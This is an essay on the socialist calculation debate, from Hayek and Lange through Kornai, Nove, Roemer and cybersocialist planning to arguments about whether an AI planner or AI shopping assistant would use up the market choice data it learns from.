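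Hayek next objected that the scheme suits only standardised goods. Thousands of tonnes of identical steel can have one price, and the board can see whether steel is short. But firms make most ships and buildings, and much machinery, to order, so the board has no stock to watch. To price one ferry, it would have to study the calculations of every shipyard that might build it and every company that might want it. Even for ordinary goods, the board would set one price for a whole class and ignore differences of quality, time and place. A manager whose town had run out of some part could not offer to pay more for next-day delivery.

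The board could let the shipyard and the ferry company agree on a price themselves. That would solve the problem, but it would also bring back the market for capital goods, which Lange and Dickinson had set out to replace.

Hayek's strongest objection is to the rule that managers must produce at the lowest cost, which assumes that somebody knows what that cost is. He argued that people have to discover the cheapest method, sometimes almost from day to day, and that the person who finds it often isn't the one running the existing plant. In a competitive market, that person can set up a business and undercut the others, but under fixed prices she has to convince the board before she has any results to show. Barone had already said that only large experiments could find the cheapest methods, but under Lange's two rules, nobody is responsible for running them.

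Lange anticipated this objection, arguing that socialist administrators would have exactly the same knowledge of production methods as capitalist entrepreneurs. Hayek accepted this for all the managers taken together. But the board may not know what they know, or be able to tell when a manager has missed a cheaper method. To check whether a manager kept costs as low as possible, the board's inspectors would have to redo her job by working out what she could have done instead. Hayek expected managers to respond by choosing whatever they could best defend afterwards. Dickinson wanted to discourage reckless gambles by giving managers bonuses that depended on results, but he also wrote that a loss is always a sign of failure. Hayek thought this would make managers too timid to try anything new.

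An AI planner could take over some of the inspectors' work, for example by comparing the costs of a thousand similar factories and investigating why one uses twice as much electricity as the rest. The comparison would reveal only methods that someone already uses.

### Lange's computer

Lange returned to the subject in a short 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*. Computers had made his old scheme look clumsy, and his new answer to Hayek was "so what's the trouble?" Planners could put the equations into a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He described the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age, which finds prices by repeated correction and may never settle. Its corrections also make some people richer and others poorer along the way, while a computer can try many wrong prices without affecting anyone's income.

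This answers Pareto's point about the number of equations. It doesn't answer Barone's or Hayek's, because someone still has to supply the production methods and demands that go into the equations. Socialist countries sold consumer goods in shops, and Lange wrote that planners could use computers to forecast sales, but that the market would later have to confirm the forecasts. The AI buyer in the example makes this confirmation worthless, because the same estimate produces both the forecast and the sales.

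Lange gave the market a smaller role in long-term investment because current prices reflect current conditions, which a big investment changes. His example was that building a television industry creates the demand for television sets. For such decisions he preferred shadow prices, which planners compute from the plan itself. He had a point, since there were no past television sales to learn from. But a computed price for a new product depends on a guess about how much people will want it, and only buyers' choices can show whether that guess was right.

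### Later market socialists and firms that never fail

According to *Oskar Lange's Market Socialism*, Lange came to think that reformers' visions are worth little compared with social experience. Eastern Europe soon provided much of that experience. In 1968, Hungary stopped giving most of its state firms detailed production targets and told them to make profits. The Hungarian economist János Kornai found that firms that lost money afterwards rarely closed, because the state rescued them with subsidies, tax relief, easy loans or permission to charge more. He called this a soft budget constraint. A manager who expects a rescue has good reason to order plenty of steel, whatever its price.

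Suppose the buyers in the earlier example are now state firms, which would order 100 − 2p units of steel if they had to cover their own costs. Because they expect a rescue, they order 80 units at any price. Trial-and-error pricing then settles at 30, where suppliers provide 80 units, although the firms would order only 40 if they had to cover their own costs. As with the AI buyer, supply equals demand and the price is wrong. The cause is different, since these managers may know what the steel is worth to them but have no binding budget to make them act on it.

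Hodgson (2016) argues that both sides of the original debate paid too little attention to the legal institutions behind markets, such as property and contract. Kornai's firms show why these institutions matter, because a price carries less information when a firm can legally go bankrupt but everyone knows it won't.

Later market socialists brought back more of the market. King defines a socialist as someone who thinks that capitalism has very serious problems and that solving them requires a substantial degree of common ownership. This definition leaves open who sets prices, and three well-known proposals differ on it.

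Alec Nove, a British expert on the Soviet economy, thought that no central office could handle the detail of a modern economy. In *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983) he proposed a mixture of state firms, cooperatives and small private businesses, most of which would negotiate prices with their suppliers and customers. The state would keep control of large investments and natural monopolies such as electricity. Hayek's ferry would no longer be a problem, because the shipyard and the ferry company would bargain over it.

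The economist John Roemer also wanted to keep something like a stock market. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994) every adult, rich or poor, receives the same number of coupons, which can buy shares in firms but can't be sold for money. Investors have to choose between firms, because a coupon spent on one can't go to another. If they expect a firm to do badly, its share price in coupons falls, and the banks that lend to it can take the fall as a warning. Roemer's plan therefore produces a signal that Lange's lacked, an opinion on each firm's prospects from people who lose something if they are wrong. But the plan would still need banks willing to let a firm fail.

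Diane Elson, a British economist, was more concerned with what firms hide from one another. In a 1988 article she proposed that public commissions organise the markets, suggest starting prices and make firms open their books, so that buyers could see what a product cost to make and how its producer treated workers. Much of this information would come through elicitation, since firms would be required to report it, and someone would need to check whether it was true.

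### Which signals these models protect

All of these models keep the signals that people give as shoppers and workers. Lange's model gives up most signals between firms: what one manager would bid for another's machine, what a newcomer thinks she can make more cheaply, and what traders expect a price to be next year. It also loses the saver's choice between consuming now and later. Nove's model restores bargaining between firms, and Roemer's restores part of what investors know. Giving up the market for capital goods seems to be the most damaging of Lange's choices, because it removes the newcomer who proves a cheaper method by using it, and neither faster computers nor better records of consumer demand can replace her.

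The protection for consumer signals is also weaker than it looks. Lange and Dickinson protected them from a government that might ration goods or assign people to jobs. Their proposals kept the shops open and left people free to choose, which in the 1930s was enough to ensure that people made their own choices. If a household lets an AI planner fill its cart, the shops are still open and the household is still free to choose, but the board now receives the AI's estimate of what the household wants.

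## Cybernetic planning: computed costs and observed demand

Lange's 1967 essay didn't specify which equations his computer should solve. Economists and mathematicians had already written down most of them, and since the 1990s a few socialist authors have combined them into a design for a whole economy. The design is often called cybersocialism, after cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. In it, factories don't buy from one another. A computer calculates each product's cost from a description of how factories make things, and planners find out what people want by watching how they spend a limited budget in shops.

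### From final demand to total output

The economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to calculate how much an economy must produce in total to deliver a given list of goods to consumers. Total output is larger than what consumers receive, because industries use up each other's products. In Leontief's equation,

x = Ax + d

x is the list of total outputs, d is the list of goods that consumers want (final demand), and A is a table showing how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other good.

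Suppose an economy makes only steel and electricity. Each unit of electricity uses up 0.2 units of steel, each unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, and households want 90 units of electricity and no steel. Then

steel = 0.2 × electricity

electricity = 0.5 × steel + 90

The solution is 100 units of electricity and 20 of steel. A planner can also reach it in rounds. Making 90 units of electricity takes 18 units of steel. Making that steel takes 9 more units of electricity, which take 1.8 more units of steel, and so on. Each round is a tenth the size of the one before.

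If the planner wrongly believes that households want 99 units, the solution becomes 110 units of electricity and 22 of steel. These figures balance just as exactly as the correct ones. The planner can use the equation to check whether a plan is consistent with d, but has to get d from somewhere else.

Most governments publish tables of this kind, though in money rather than physical units (Samothrakis, 2020, *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*). The basic method has no time dimension and allows only one recipe for each good, so planners can't use it to choose between two ways of making a pump.

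### Shadow prices without trade

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, used linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan when resources are limited, to solve how to choose between production methods. He and Leontief later won the Nobel prize in economics, as Boettke, Candela and Truitt recount in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*.

Take the pump factory's two methods again, A with 3 units of steel and 10 hours of labour per pump and B with 1 unit and 20 hours. Suppose the planner has 100 units of steel and 1,000 hours of labour and wants as many pumps as possible. If a is the number of pumps made by method A and b the number made by method B, the problem is to

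maximise a + b

while keeping 3a + b ≤ 100 (steel)

and 10a + 20b ≤ 1,000 (labour)

The best plan makes 20 pumps by method A and 40 by method B, and uses up all the steel and labour. One more unit of steel would raise the best plan's output from 60 pumps to 60.2, so the shadow price of steel is 0.2 pumps. One more hour of labour would add 0.04 pumps, so a unit of steel is worth 5 hours of labour. The planner has found this price without anyone buying or selling steel, and it is also the price at which both methods would cost the same for a pump factory in a market.

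Shadow prices depend on what is scarce. If the planner had only 20 units of steel, it would make 20 pumps by method B and leave 600 hours of labour idle. Another hour of labour would then be worth nothing, and another unit of steel would be worth one pump.

This answers a large part of Mises's question about comparing costs, as long as planners know the available methods, the available resources and what they are trying to produce. The last condition is harder to meet when the economy makes bread as well as pumps, because the planner needs to know how much bread is worth a pump. Kantorovich's planners set fixed proportions for the goods to be produced. In a small example from Dapprich's *Rationality and Distribution in the Socialist Economy* (2020), the computer finds the plan that produces the most corn, coal and bread in the ratio 6:7:10. If people want less coal than this, the plan makes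 too much of it, and the shadow prices of everything that goes into mining are wrong too.

### Cybersyn

Planners also need a way to detect production problems. An early attempt to provide one was Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government built in Chile between 1971 and 1973. The government had nationalised many factories and struggled to keep track of them. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cyberneticist, designed a system in which factories sent figures such as output, stocks of raw materials and absences to the capital by telex, a network of teleprinters. Software compared each figure with the factory's recent record. If a figure looked unusual, the system alerted the factory's managers first, and alerted the officials above them only if the managers didn't fix the problem within a set time.

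Cybersyn never ran in full. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used its telex network to find out where supplies were short and send the remaining trucks there. Augusto Pinochet's coup ended the project in September 1973, and Samothrakis writes that its dismantling was hurried. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, considers Cybersyn important because it treated planning as feedback, in which data came from many places and people made the decisions. He doesn't think it proved that anyone could optimise a national economy from the centre.

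Passing only unresolved problems upward partly answers Hayek's point about the person on the spot. A manager who knew that a machine was down for cleaning didn't have to explain this to a ministry. But the reports were about factories, so a factory that steadily made shoes nobody liked would have looked normal until the unsold shoes filled its warehouse.

### The double control loop

In their 1993 book *Towards a New Socialism*, computer scientist Paul Cockshott and economist Allin Cottrell proposed using consumers' purchases to correct the plan. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, call this method a double control loop. Shops first adjust the price of each consumer good by trial and error until people buy exactly what is on the shelves. Planners then compare this clearing price with the cost of making the good. They raise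 the good's output target in the next plan if the price is above the cost and cut it if the price is below.

In Dapprich's version, people pay with tokens they can spend in shops but can't pass on to each other. In his example, 1,000 bottles of beer and 1,000 of lemonade both clear at one token each, but a beer costs 1.1 tokens to produce and a lemonade 0.9. Some beer drinkers wouldn't pay what it costs to produce, while others might buy more lemonade if it were cheaper. The next plan therefore contains less beer and more lemonade.

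Lange's board learned what steel was worth from managers' orders. In the double control loop, a computer calculates steel's value from the recipes, the available resources and the output targets, without managers ordering it or anyone paying for it. The targets come from token spending, so almost everything the planners learn about what people want depends on people choosing for themselves in shops. Dapprich also lets workers give up some of their tokens for shorter hours, which shows how much they value free time.

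Cockshott and Cottrell measured costs in hours of labour. This measure ignores how much scarce material each product uses, an objection Mises raised against Engels. Dapprich therefore replaces labour values with costs from linear programming. To find the cost of a beer, the computer solves the whole plan again as if one beer were available for free, and records how much more the economy could produce. That gain is what people normally give up to have the beer.

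### Dapprich's simulation

Dapprich tested both ways of measuring cost in a simulated economy with 1,000 consumers, who each had 100 tokens per round of shopping. Consumers picked products one at a time at random, weighted by taste, bought each one they could afford, and stopped after five failures in a row. Prices changed 30 times in each planning period, by 3% for every 10% gap between demand and supply. Planners then raised or lowered each target by 1%, and Dapprich examined the results after twenty periods.

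The economy had two consumer goods, A and B. Each took 3 units of labour, including the labour needed to generate energy, but A used 2 units of energy and B only 1. Each unit of energy caused one unit of emissions. With 15,000 units of labour and equal targets, the economy could make 2,500 of each good. Dapprich then capped emissions at 6,000 units, below the 7,500 that this plan would have caused.

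Planners using labour values cut both goods equally, to about 2,000 each, because both still required the same amount of labour. Planners using shadow prices assigned A twice the cost of B, because emissions were now the only scarce resource and A caused twice as many, and they gradually shifted production towards B. Both groups kept to the same cap, but the shift to B let the economy produce more goods in total.

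Dapprich also tried economies in which factories could save energy by using more labour. The table shows A's cost relative to B's in each case, with the cap in place.

| Available methods | Cost of A ÷ cost of B, labour values | Cost of A ÷ cost of B, shadow prices |
|---|---|---|
| One method for each good | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Energy-saving alternatives for both goods | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Energy-saving alternative for B only | 0.85 | 1.25 |

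When only B had an alternative, planners using labour values moved production in the wrong direction. The alternative took 4 units of labour and no energy, saving one unit of emissions for one extra unit of labour, so emissions and labour were equally valuable at the margin. Good A therefore cost 5 (3 units of labour plus 2 of emissions) and good B cost 4, which gives the ratio of 1.25. Labour accounting counted the extra work in B but not the emissions in A, so B looked more expensive and the planners shifted production towards A, the dirtier good.

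The simulation supports using shadow prices rather than labour values and shows that the two loops can work together in a tiny economy. It provides much less evidence about whether planners could keep up with a real one, because the methods, machines and consumers' tastes never changed, and unmet demand on one day had no effect on the next. Dapprich invented the simulation's consumers, but he writes that in a real economy planners would know demand from "the observed purchasing behaviour of consumers", which means d would come from people spending tokens.

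### What a 22-minute plan leaves out

Cockshott projected in 2019 that a supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for an economy with 200 million products in 22 minutes. Dapprich and Greenwood, who report this figure, note that researchers have so far computed plans only for small test economies. They add that planners could in principle recalculate such a plan daily.

The projection depends on how quickly computing time grows with the number of products. In Dapprich's tests with a standard solver, the time grew roughly as the number of products to the power of 3.3, so doubling the products made the calculation take about ten times as long. Cockshott's algorithm is faster, but accounts differ on how its computing time grows. Dapprich's thesis implies that doubling the products quadruples the time, while the later article with Greenwood gives a formula under which the time slightly more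 than doubles.

Dapprich's method would also require a separate calculation to find each product's cost. At 22 minutes each, 200 million calculations would take more than 8,000 years on one such machine. Dapprich accepts that this is impractical and suggests calculating shadow prices only for key inputs, such as labour, land and emission rights, and then adding up the inputs in each product. That seems workable, and the arithmetic is probably not the main obstacle to planning. Samothrakis solved Leontief's equation for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in under 20 seconds on a desktop computer. Fernández Salguero expects poor data, security, legal review and human decisions to cause much more trouble than the mathematics.

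These plans lack detail about particular places. Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge that Dapprich's model sets outputs and inputs for whole sectors, not for individual firms or sites. It therefore leaves out the local facts that Hayek thought statistics would miss. Planning for each site would multiply the number of variables, and someone would also have to report the local facts. Dapprich and Greenwood hope that newer optimisation techniques will help with the computing, but they leave open whether these techniques suit the problem.

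Linear programming also assumes that planners can make any fraction of anything. In the pump example, the plan with one extra unit of steel makes 20.4 pumps by one method and 39.8 by the other. A factory that can make only whole pumps needs five extra units of steel to make a sixty-first, so the first four add nothing on their own, although each has a shadow price of 0.2 pumps. Rounding makes little difference for pumps but a great deal for a dam or a railway line, where the choice is to build one or none. Methods for planning in whole units exist, but these problems are generally harder to solve, and planners can no longer use simple shadow prices to guide every decision.

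The most important omission is new products and methods, since the computer can choose only among options someone has entered. The economist Robert Murphy has argued that planners would have to consider infinitely many possible goods, including holidays on Mars. Cottrell, Cockshott and Greg Michaelson replied that markets don't do this either, because a finite number of entrepreneurs can consider only a finite number of ideas. Their reply refutes the mathematical objection, but entrepreneurs also disagree, and each can try an idea the others think is foolish. A planned economy would need some way for people to do the same.

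### When a forecast replaces a choice

The double control loop reacts to what people have already bought, so it can respond too late. If planners set October's heater output from September's purchases, they will run short every autumn. In *Input-output planning and information*, Dapprich and Cockshott (2023) therefore suggest that planners could base targets on predicted demand and use machine learning to improve the predictions. In *The Planning Daemon*, Grünberg (2023) treats discovering people's needs mainly as a forecasting problem. He criticises socialist proposals that ask consumers to write wish lists, and suggests adapting the kind of forecasting that Amazon uses. He also asks what happens politically when black-box algorithms centralise these decisions.

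Such forecasts can add to people's choices or replace them, depending on how planners use the forecasts. Suppose planners must decide in June how many winter coats to make. A coat costs 50 tokens to produce, and the model predicts that people will buy 1,000 at that price, so the planners make 1,000. If people want only 800 at 50 tokens, the shops have to cut the price to sell the rest, and the planners learn that the forecast was too high.

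If people want 1,200 coats, the shops still sell only 1,000, exactly as the model predicted, because there are no more to sell. A planner who looked only at sales would conclude that the forecast was perfect. But the clearing price rises above 50 tokens, so the planner can see that the forecast was too low. In both cases the forecast supplements choice, because people can contradict it by spending their tokens differently.

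Now suppose the planners send the coats to the 1,000 households that the model rates most likely to want one, and deduct 50 tokens from each. The records show 1,000 coats at 50 tokens, but they reflect the model's forecast rather than the households' choices. The measured error is zero whether or not people want the coats, and retraining the model on these records would make it more confident without making it more accurate.

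A forecast can also prevent the choices that would test it. If the model predicts that nobody wants green coats, the planners make none, and shoppers can't show that the prediction is wrong by buying one. Retailers also drop products they expect not to sell, but a competitor who disagrees can stock green coats and see whether people buy them. A single national plan has no competitors unless its designers provide for them.

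Amazon's success at forecasting is therefore good evidence for the more modest use of forecasts. Amazon predicts what customers will order so that it can have the goods ready, and every day it can check those predictions against actual orders. This record doesn't show that the forecasts would stay accurate if Amazon shipped the goods without waiting for orders.

Samothrakis comes closer to replacing choices. He wants to take basic goods out of the market and deliver them directly to people, whom the planner would group into consumption profiles. Planners would learn these profiles from "existing buying habits, direct questions and/or voting", and every person would also report current and expected demand each day. But once the planner delivers rice, people stop buying it and produce no new buying habits to learn from. The planner would then have to rely on the daily reports, in which people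 can ask for more rice without giving anything up. Samothrakis limits the risk by leaving scarce goods to the market and choosing needs that most people share and that change slowly. This is reasonable for electricity or rice, but would be much less so for clothes.

### The dispute over discovery

Austrian School economists, who follow Mises and Hayek, think none of this machinery answers their objection. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that better computation can't replace discovery through competition. In *Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, Lambert and Fegley (2023) draw on Mises to argue that capital accounting needs money prices, which form only through the actions of consumers and entrepreneurs.

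Boettke and Candela, like Lavoie, see the central problem as finding the few economical production plans among the many possible ones. Dapprich and Greenwood answer this convincingly, because linear programming does that. In the pump example, the computer found the best combination of two workable methods, although its inputs did not specify which was cheaper. It could do the same with a much longer list of methods.

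The Austrians' best response is Hayek's objection to Lange, that someone first has to discover the methods on the list. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that shadow prices could guide inventors too. An engineer who sees that a unit of steel is worth 5 hours of labour knows that 3 hours of extra work to save a unit is worthwhile. That is true, but she still needs materials and a workshop to find out whether her idea works. Dapprich and Greenwood admit that Cockshott's and Dapprich's proposals don't directly explain how a planned economy would organise innovation. Inventors couldn't own a share of the firm, though they might receive extra consumer goods as a reward. The Austrians have the stronger argument on this point until someone works out who may try an unproven method and who bears the loss if it fails.

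Lambert and Fegley's point about capital is also harder to answer than the one about choosing methods. The value of a machine that makes heaters depends on how many heaters people will want over the next ten years. In a market, its price reflects the guesses of buyers and sellers who lose money if they guess wrong. A planner can compute a shadow price for the machine over several years, as Cockshott's five-year plans allow, but the result depends on the planner's own forecast of demand. Comparing plans based on different forecasts would show how much the machine's value depends on the forecast, but not which forecast to believe. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) thinks that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle, but he argues that abolishing the market would remove the entrepreneurs who drive allocation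 and that AI could not recreate them.

The two sides also disagree about consumers. Boettke and Candela object that Dapprich and Cockshott don't explain how planners would discover preferences as conditions change. Dapprich and Greenwood answer that token prices already reveal them, since a change in taste alters demand, then prices and finally output targets. This seems right for goods already in the shops. But, as with Lange's board, it works only if people spend the tokens themselves and don't leave the shopping to an AI.

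### A planner that beats the market in simulation

Fernández Salguero's paper, published in June 2026, directly compares a planner with two simulated markets. The program generates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives an imperfect estimate of demand, solves Leontief's equation and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. The augmented market adds smoother price changes and reserve supply. A separate part of the program combines eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality and administrative cost, into a single loss, where lower is better.

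Across ten economies, the mean loss was 0.1018 for the planner, 0.3072 for the ordinary market and 0.2679 for the augmented market. The planner also did better in five other economies and in a hundred more that Fernández Salguero generated as an extra check. A search found no conditions under which the augmented market would outperform the planner.

Fernández Salguero himself gives strong reasons not to read this as a victory for planning. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and in the economy he examined, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7%) had no firm. No firm could enter an empty sector, however high its price rose, but the planner could set output in every sector. Simulating more economies doesn't fix this, since they start with about 59 empty sectors on average.

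The rules also favour the planner in other ways. The planner uses the table of which industries need which inputs, while the market's firms produce without buying inputs from each other. The program counts the planner's total output as if all of it could go to consumers. In the two-good example, this would mean counting 100 units of electricity against a demand of 90, although the steelworks had used 10 of them. The planner raises essential goods to at least 94% of demand whenever capacity allows, and the markets have no comparable rule. The program also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Fernández Salguero concludes that the benchmark verifies the software but doesn't establish that planning works better in reality.

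It also doesn't test displacement. The program draws the true demand for each sector before anyone plans or trades, and the planner then sees

observed demand = true demand × random error

before making a further correction with local information. The size of the random error depends on a setting for data noise, not on who runs the economy or whether people still shop. In one test, the planner's estimates were off by 3.3% on average. A planner that had made everyone's purchases for thirty years would receive an equally good signal.

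The benchmark would be more informative if the planner had to estimate demand from the purchases people still made themselves. Random error would then grow roughly with one over the square root of the share of purchases they made. A typical error of 4% when people make all their own purchases would become 40% when they make only 1% of them. The program would also need to include a systematic error, like the grocery service's low estimate of demand for oat milk.

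## Can an AI planner outlast the market it learned from?

Fernández Salguero's program gives its planner an estimate of what people want, but a real planner would need a source for that estimate. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) argues that an AI planner that replaced the market would cut off its own supply of information. The argument is a short part of the paper, which is mostly about why capitalism has survived so many predictions of its collapse.

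### How a planner could use up its own source

Together with assumptions that Ova makes elsewhere in the paper, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI planner learns what people want from records of choices they made under binding budgets.
2. If the planner replaces prices, people stop making those choices.
3. Wants and costs keep changing, so the old records go out of date.
4. Nothing else gives the planner the same information.

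Ova concludes that a planner that replaces the market eventually loses the information it needs to plan well, but doesn't claim to have proved this. Ova says a working method of finding out people's true preferences and costs without binding budgets would refute the argument, but knows of no candidate. Surveys don't qualify because people can exaggerate their answers without giving anything up. Ova also thinks surveys miss some preferences because people don't know them until they have to choose.

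Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, describe a different failure, in which the data keep arriving but get worse. A planner's decisions change what factories make and what people consume, and records of that production and consumption become the data for its next decisions, so an error can spread. If the planner overestimates steel output, it promises too much steel to the pump factories, then too many pumps to the farms, and the resulting figures for pumps and crops mislead it again. Gmeiner and Harper would judge an AI planner by whether people could tell its results from those of a market, but they point out that once the planner runs everything, there is no market left to compare it with.

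A planner seems more likely to fail this way than by running out of data, and the failure would be harder to notice, as with the AI buyer that overestimated demand under Lange's scheme.

Gmeiner and Harper also worry about what the planner would do to people who disagree with it. A planner needs a way to detect when people depart from the plan. An entrepreneur who tries something new looks like such a departure, so the system would flag her. Officials could then let her continue or shut her down. If they shut her down, they remove the person whose success could have shown that the plan was wrong.

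Megger (2025) takes a more radical position in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, following the economist James Buchanan in holding that people don't have well-defined aims before they choose. If so, a planner that stopped people from choosing would have no preferences to find, however good its sensors were. Megger accepts that AI models trained on social media data can predict consumers' choices fairly well, but argues that the models can't foresee innovations and that a forecast gives nobody a reason to act on it.

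Megger's case rests partly on the idea that human judgement doesn't follow an algorithm, which the physicist Roger Penrose inferred from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. This part is weak, because a planner doesn't have to think like a shopper to predict that she will buy milk. The claim that people form their preferences by choosing is more serious and doesn't depend on Penrose.

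### The weaker objection about computing

Ova presents the loss of data as one half of a dilemma. The other half is that nobody could calculate the best plan before the data became outdated. Ova considers this second argument weaker and abandons much of its popular version.

Ova estimates that a plan for a realistic economy needs at least ten billion variables once it covers places and dates as well as goods. Under the classical bound for linear programming, the number of steps grows as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 3 billion years to solve a plan of that size. The best bound now known has an exponent of about 2.37, which cuts the time to about six days. That is quite fast for a five-year plan, though slow for managing grocery supplies.

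The remaining problems involve choices that come in whole units, such as whether to build a dam. In general, these problems are at least as hard as 3-SAT, a puzzle about setting true-or-false switches to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Ova assumes that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved or refuted. If the assumption holds, no algorithm can solve every such puzzle in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size.

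Researchers had also long worked with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input. OpenAI published its own refutation.

This is a big result in theoretical computer science, but a planner would gain almost nothing from it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which resembles planning delivery routes, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses,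 which is more than any computer could store.

These results are about solving the worst cases exactly, while a planner only needs a good plan. Ova concedes that markets don't find the best allocation either. Computational difficulty is therefore a poor reason to expect an AI planner to fail, and unlimited computing power wouldn't bring back missing data.

### Which choices would end

Some planners could replace most prices without ending the choices they learn from. In Cockshott and Cottrell's design, for example, people still spend a limited number of tokens in shops. Ova argues that the data objection would still apply to this design even if planners could do all the computing. That seems wrong for consumer goods, because shoppers must still give up some goods to buy others.

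Ova's argument about costs is stronger. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* similarly argues that large AI models compress market data but lack information about opportunity costs, the values of forgone alternatives, which it says only competitive bidding reveals. Shadow prices can supply opportunity costs for production methods that planners already know, but not for untried ones.

An AI planner can also end people's choices while prices remain, if households let it do their shopping. Ova's argument therefore depends on who makes the choices rather than on whether the economy has prices. It fails, at least in part, against a socialist planner that keeps the shops open to human shoppers, and it applies to a shopping assistant in an ordinary market economy.

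Ova also overstates how much AI systems depend on budgeted choices. They learn from reviews, conversations and paid comparisons too. These sources reveal little about trade-offs, but a message like "my son is allergic to nuts" is more informative than years of purchases in which the family happened not to buy nuts.

Whether anything could replace market choices is partly a matter of definition. Ova argues that attaching a cost to people's reports amounts to reinventing the price. Suppose a planner gave real budgets to 10,000 households, let them choose for themselves, and used what it learned to supply ten million others. Ova wouldn't count this as a refutation, because the 10,000 budgets are binding, but 99.9% of households would be living without a market. At most, the argument shows that a planner needs some choices made under binding budgets, but not how many.

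### How quickly old records wear out

If people's wants changed slowly enough, a planner could live on its old records for decades. Suppose that the correlation between how much different households like a food this year and how much they liked it last year is 0.99, where 1 would mean no change in who likes it most and 0 would mean that last year's tastes say nothing about this year's. If tastes drift at the same rate every year, the old records lose value like this:

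| Correlation from one year to the next | Share of differences in taste that the records explain after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 5% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much a small difference in drift matters. A planner that supplied salt or electricity might do well for a generation, while one that supplied clothes would soon be guessing.

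The planner could not determine which row it was in without new data. It could measure how fast tastes drifted while people still shopped, but not whether the drift had since sped up. Its own plan might also speed up the drift, since a family that receives rice every week may lose interest in it or learn new ways to cook it. Costs can change more suddenly than tastes, because a mine can flood overnight.

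The Soviet Union provides a rough historical check. By Ova's dating, it ran for sixty-two years, from 1929 to 1991, without prices that balanced supply and demand, so an economy evidently doesn't collapse quickly without them. But Soviet planners still had some signals, since people spent limited wages in shops.

They also queued. Ova explains that when the state holds a price too low, the queue grows until the wait makes up the difference:

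waiting time = (clearing price − official price) ÷ value of an hour

If bread would sell for 5 roubles but its official price is 3, buyers who value their time at 4 roubles an hour will wait half an hour for it. A planner can therefore infer a shortage from the length of the queue, although this signal gives extra weight to people with time to spare. An AI agent could wait in an online queue while taking almost none of its owner's time, and the planner could then learn very little from the queue's length.

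### Prices borrowed from outside

A planner may not need its own market if it can use another one. Megger notes that supporters of planning like to cite Walmart, which plans its operations internally on a scale larger than many national economies. Ova replies, much as Mises did about the branches of large firms, that outside prices keep Walmart's plan in check. Ova also cites the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that a firm grows until doing one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market. Without a market, Walmart could not tell when it had grown too large.

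Whole countries have borrowed prices too. Members of Comecon, the trade organisation of the Soviet Union and its allies, took the prices for their trade with each other from capitalist markets and smoothed out the swings, as Nenovsky and Marinova (2026) recount in *Bulgarian Economists on the Development of an Independent Basis for Price Formation*. From 1958 to 1971, economists in the bloc worked on replacing these with prices based on the members' own costs. Bulgarian economists were especially keen because Bulgaria specialised in food and raw materials, and food was getting cheaper on world markets compared with machinery.

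Comecon never switched to independent prices, but that doesn't settle whether socialist planners could have worked out prices without capitalist ones to copy. Jacques Aroyo, a Bulgarian economist who had supported independent prices, explained in 1974 that introducing them would have disrupted existing trade, payments and production. This was a reason not to switch, but it doesn't prove that the new prices couldn't be calculated. Bakos (1985), however, in *The Connection between External and Home Market Prices in CMEA Countries*, thought that the calculation involved insoluble technical problems and that its results would be just as artificial as the prices Comecon already used.

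By the 1980s, according to Bakos, Comecon members traded each year at the average capitalist price of the previous five years. If the world price of a metal doubled from 10 to 20 and stayed there, Comecon's price would still be 10 in the year of the rise, then 12, 14, 16 and 18, reaching 20 in the fifth year after it. Most members also fixed their domestic prices and had generally revised them only every five years, while the state budget covered some or all of the difference, so a factory could go on wasting the metal for most of a decade.

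The borrowed prices had another problem besides delay. A world price measures what a country gives up by using its own steel only if the country could sell that steel abroad. If it can export a tonne for $500, using it at home means giving up $500, whatever its planners think steel is worth. But Bakos says most of what Comecon members traded could not have been sold on capitalist markets, mainly because it wasn't competitive. The borrowed prices therefore made some wasteful production look profitable and hid some real advantages.

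A shopping assistant that serves 1% of households is in a much better position, because the other 99% still help set the prices its customers pay. It can safely rely on the rest of the market for information about costs, but it can't learn its own customers' tastes in the same way, although similar households may offer some clues.

Each household that hands over its shopping uses this outside information and stops adding to it. No single household has much reason to care, because its own purchases hardly affect any price. As more households do this, the assistant has to rely on fewer people, who may differ from its customers as the remaining shoppers did in the oat milk example. If it served every household, it would have no outside information to use.

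### The case for moving knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the best opposing case. Hayek thought that decisions should stay with the person on the spot because her knowledge could not be passed on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI changes this by turning tacit knowledge into data that a firm can copy and move, and by letting a head office process far more information. Their examples include spare space in a lorry and a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which a local shopkeeper might once have known best but Walmart's analysts can now find in sales data.

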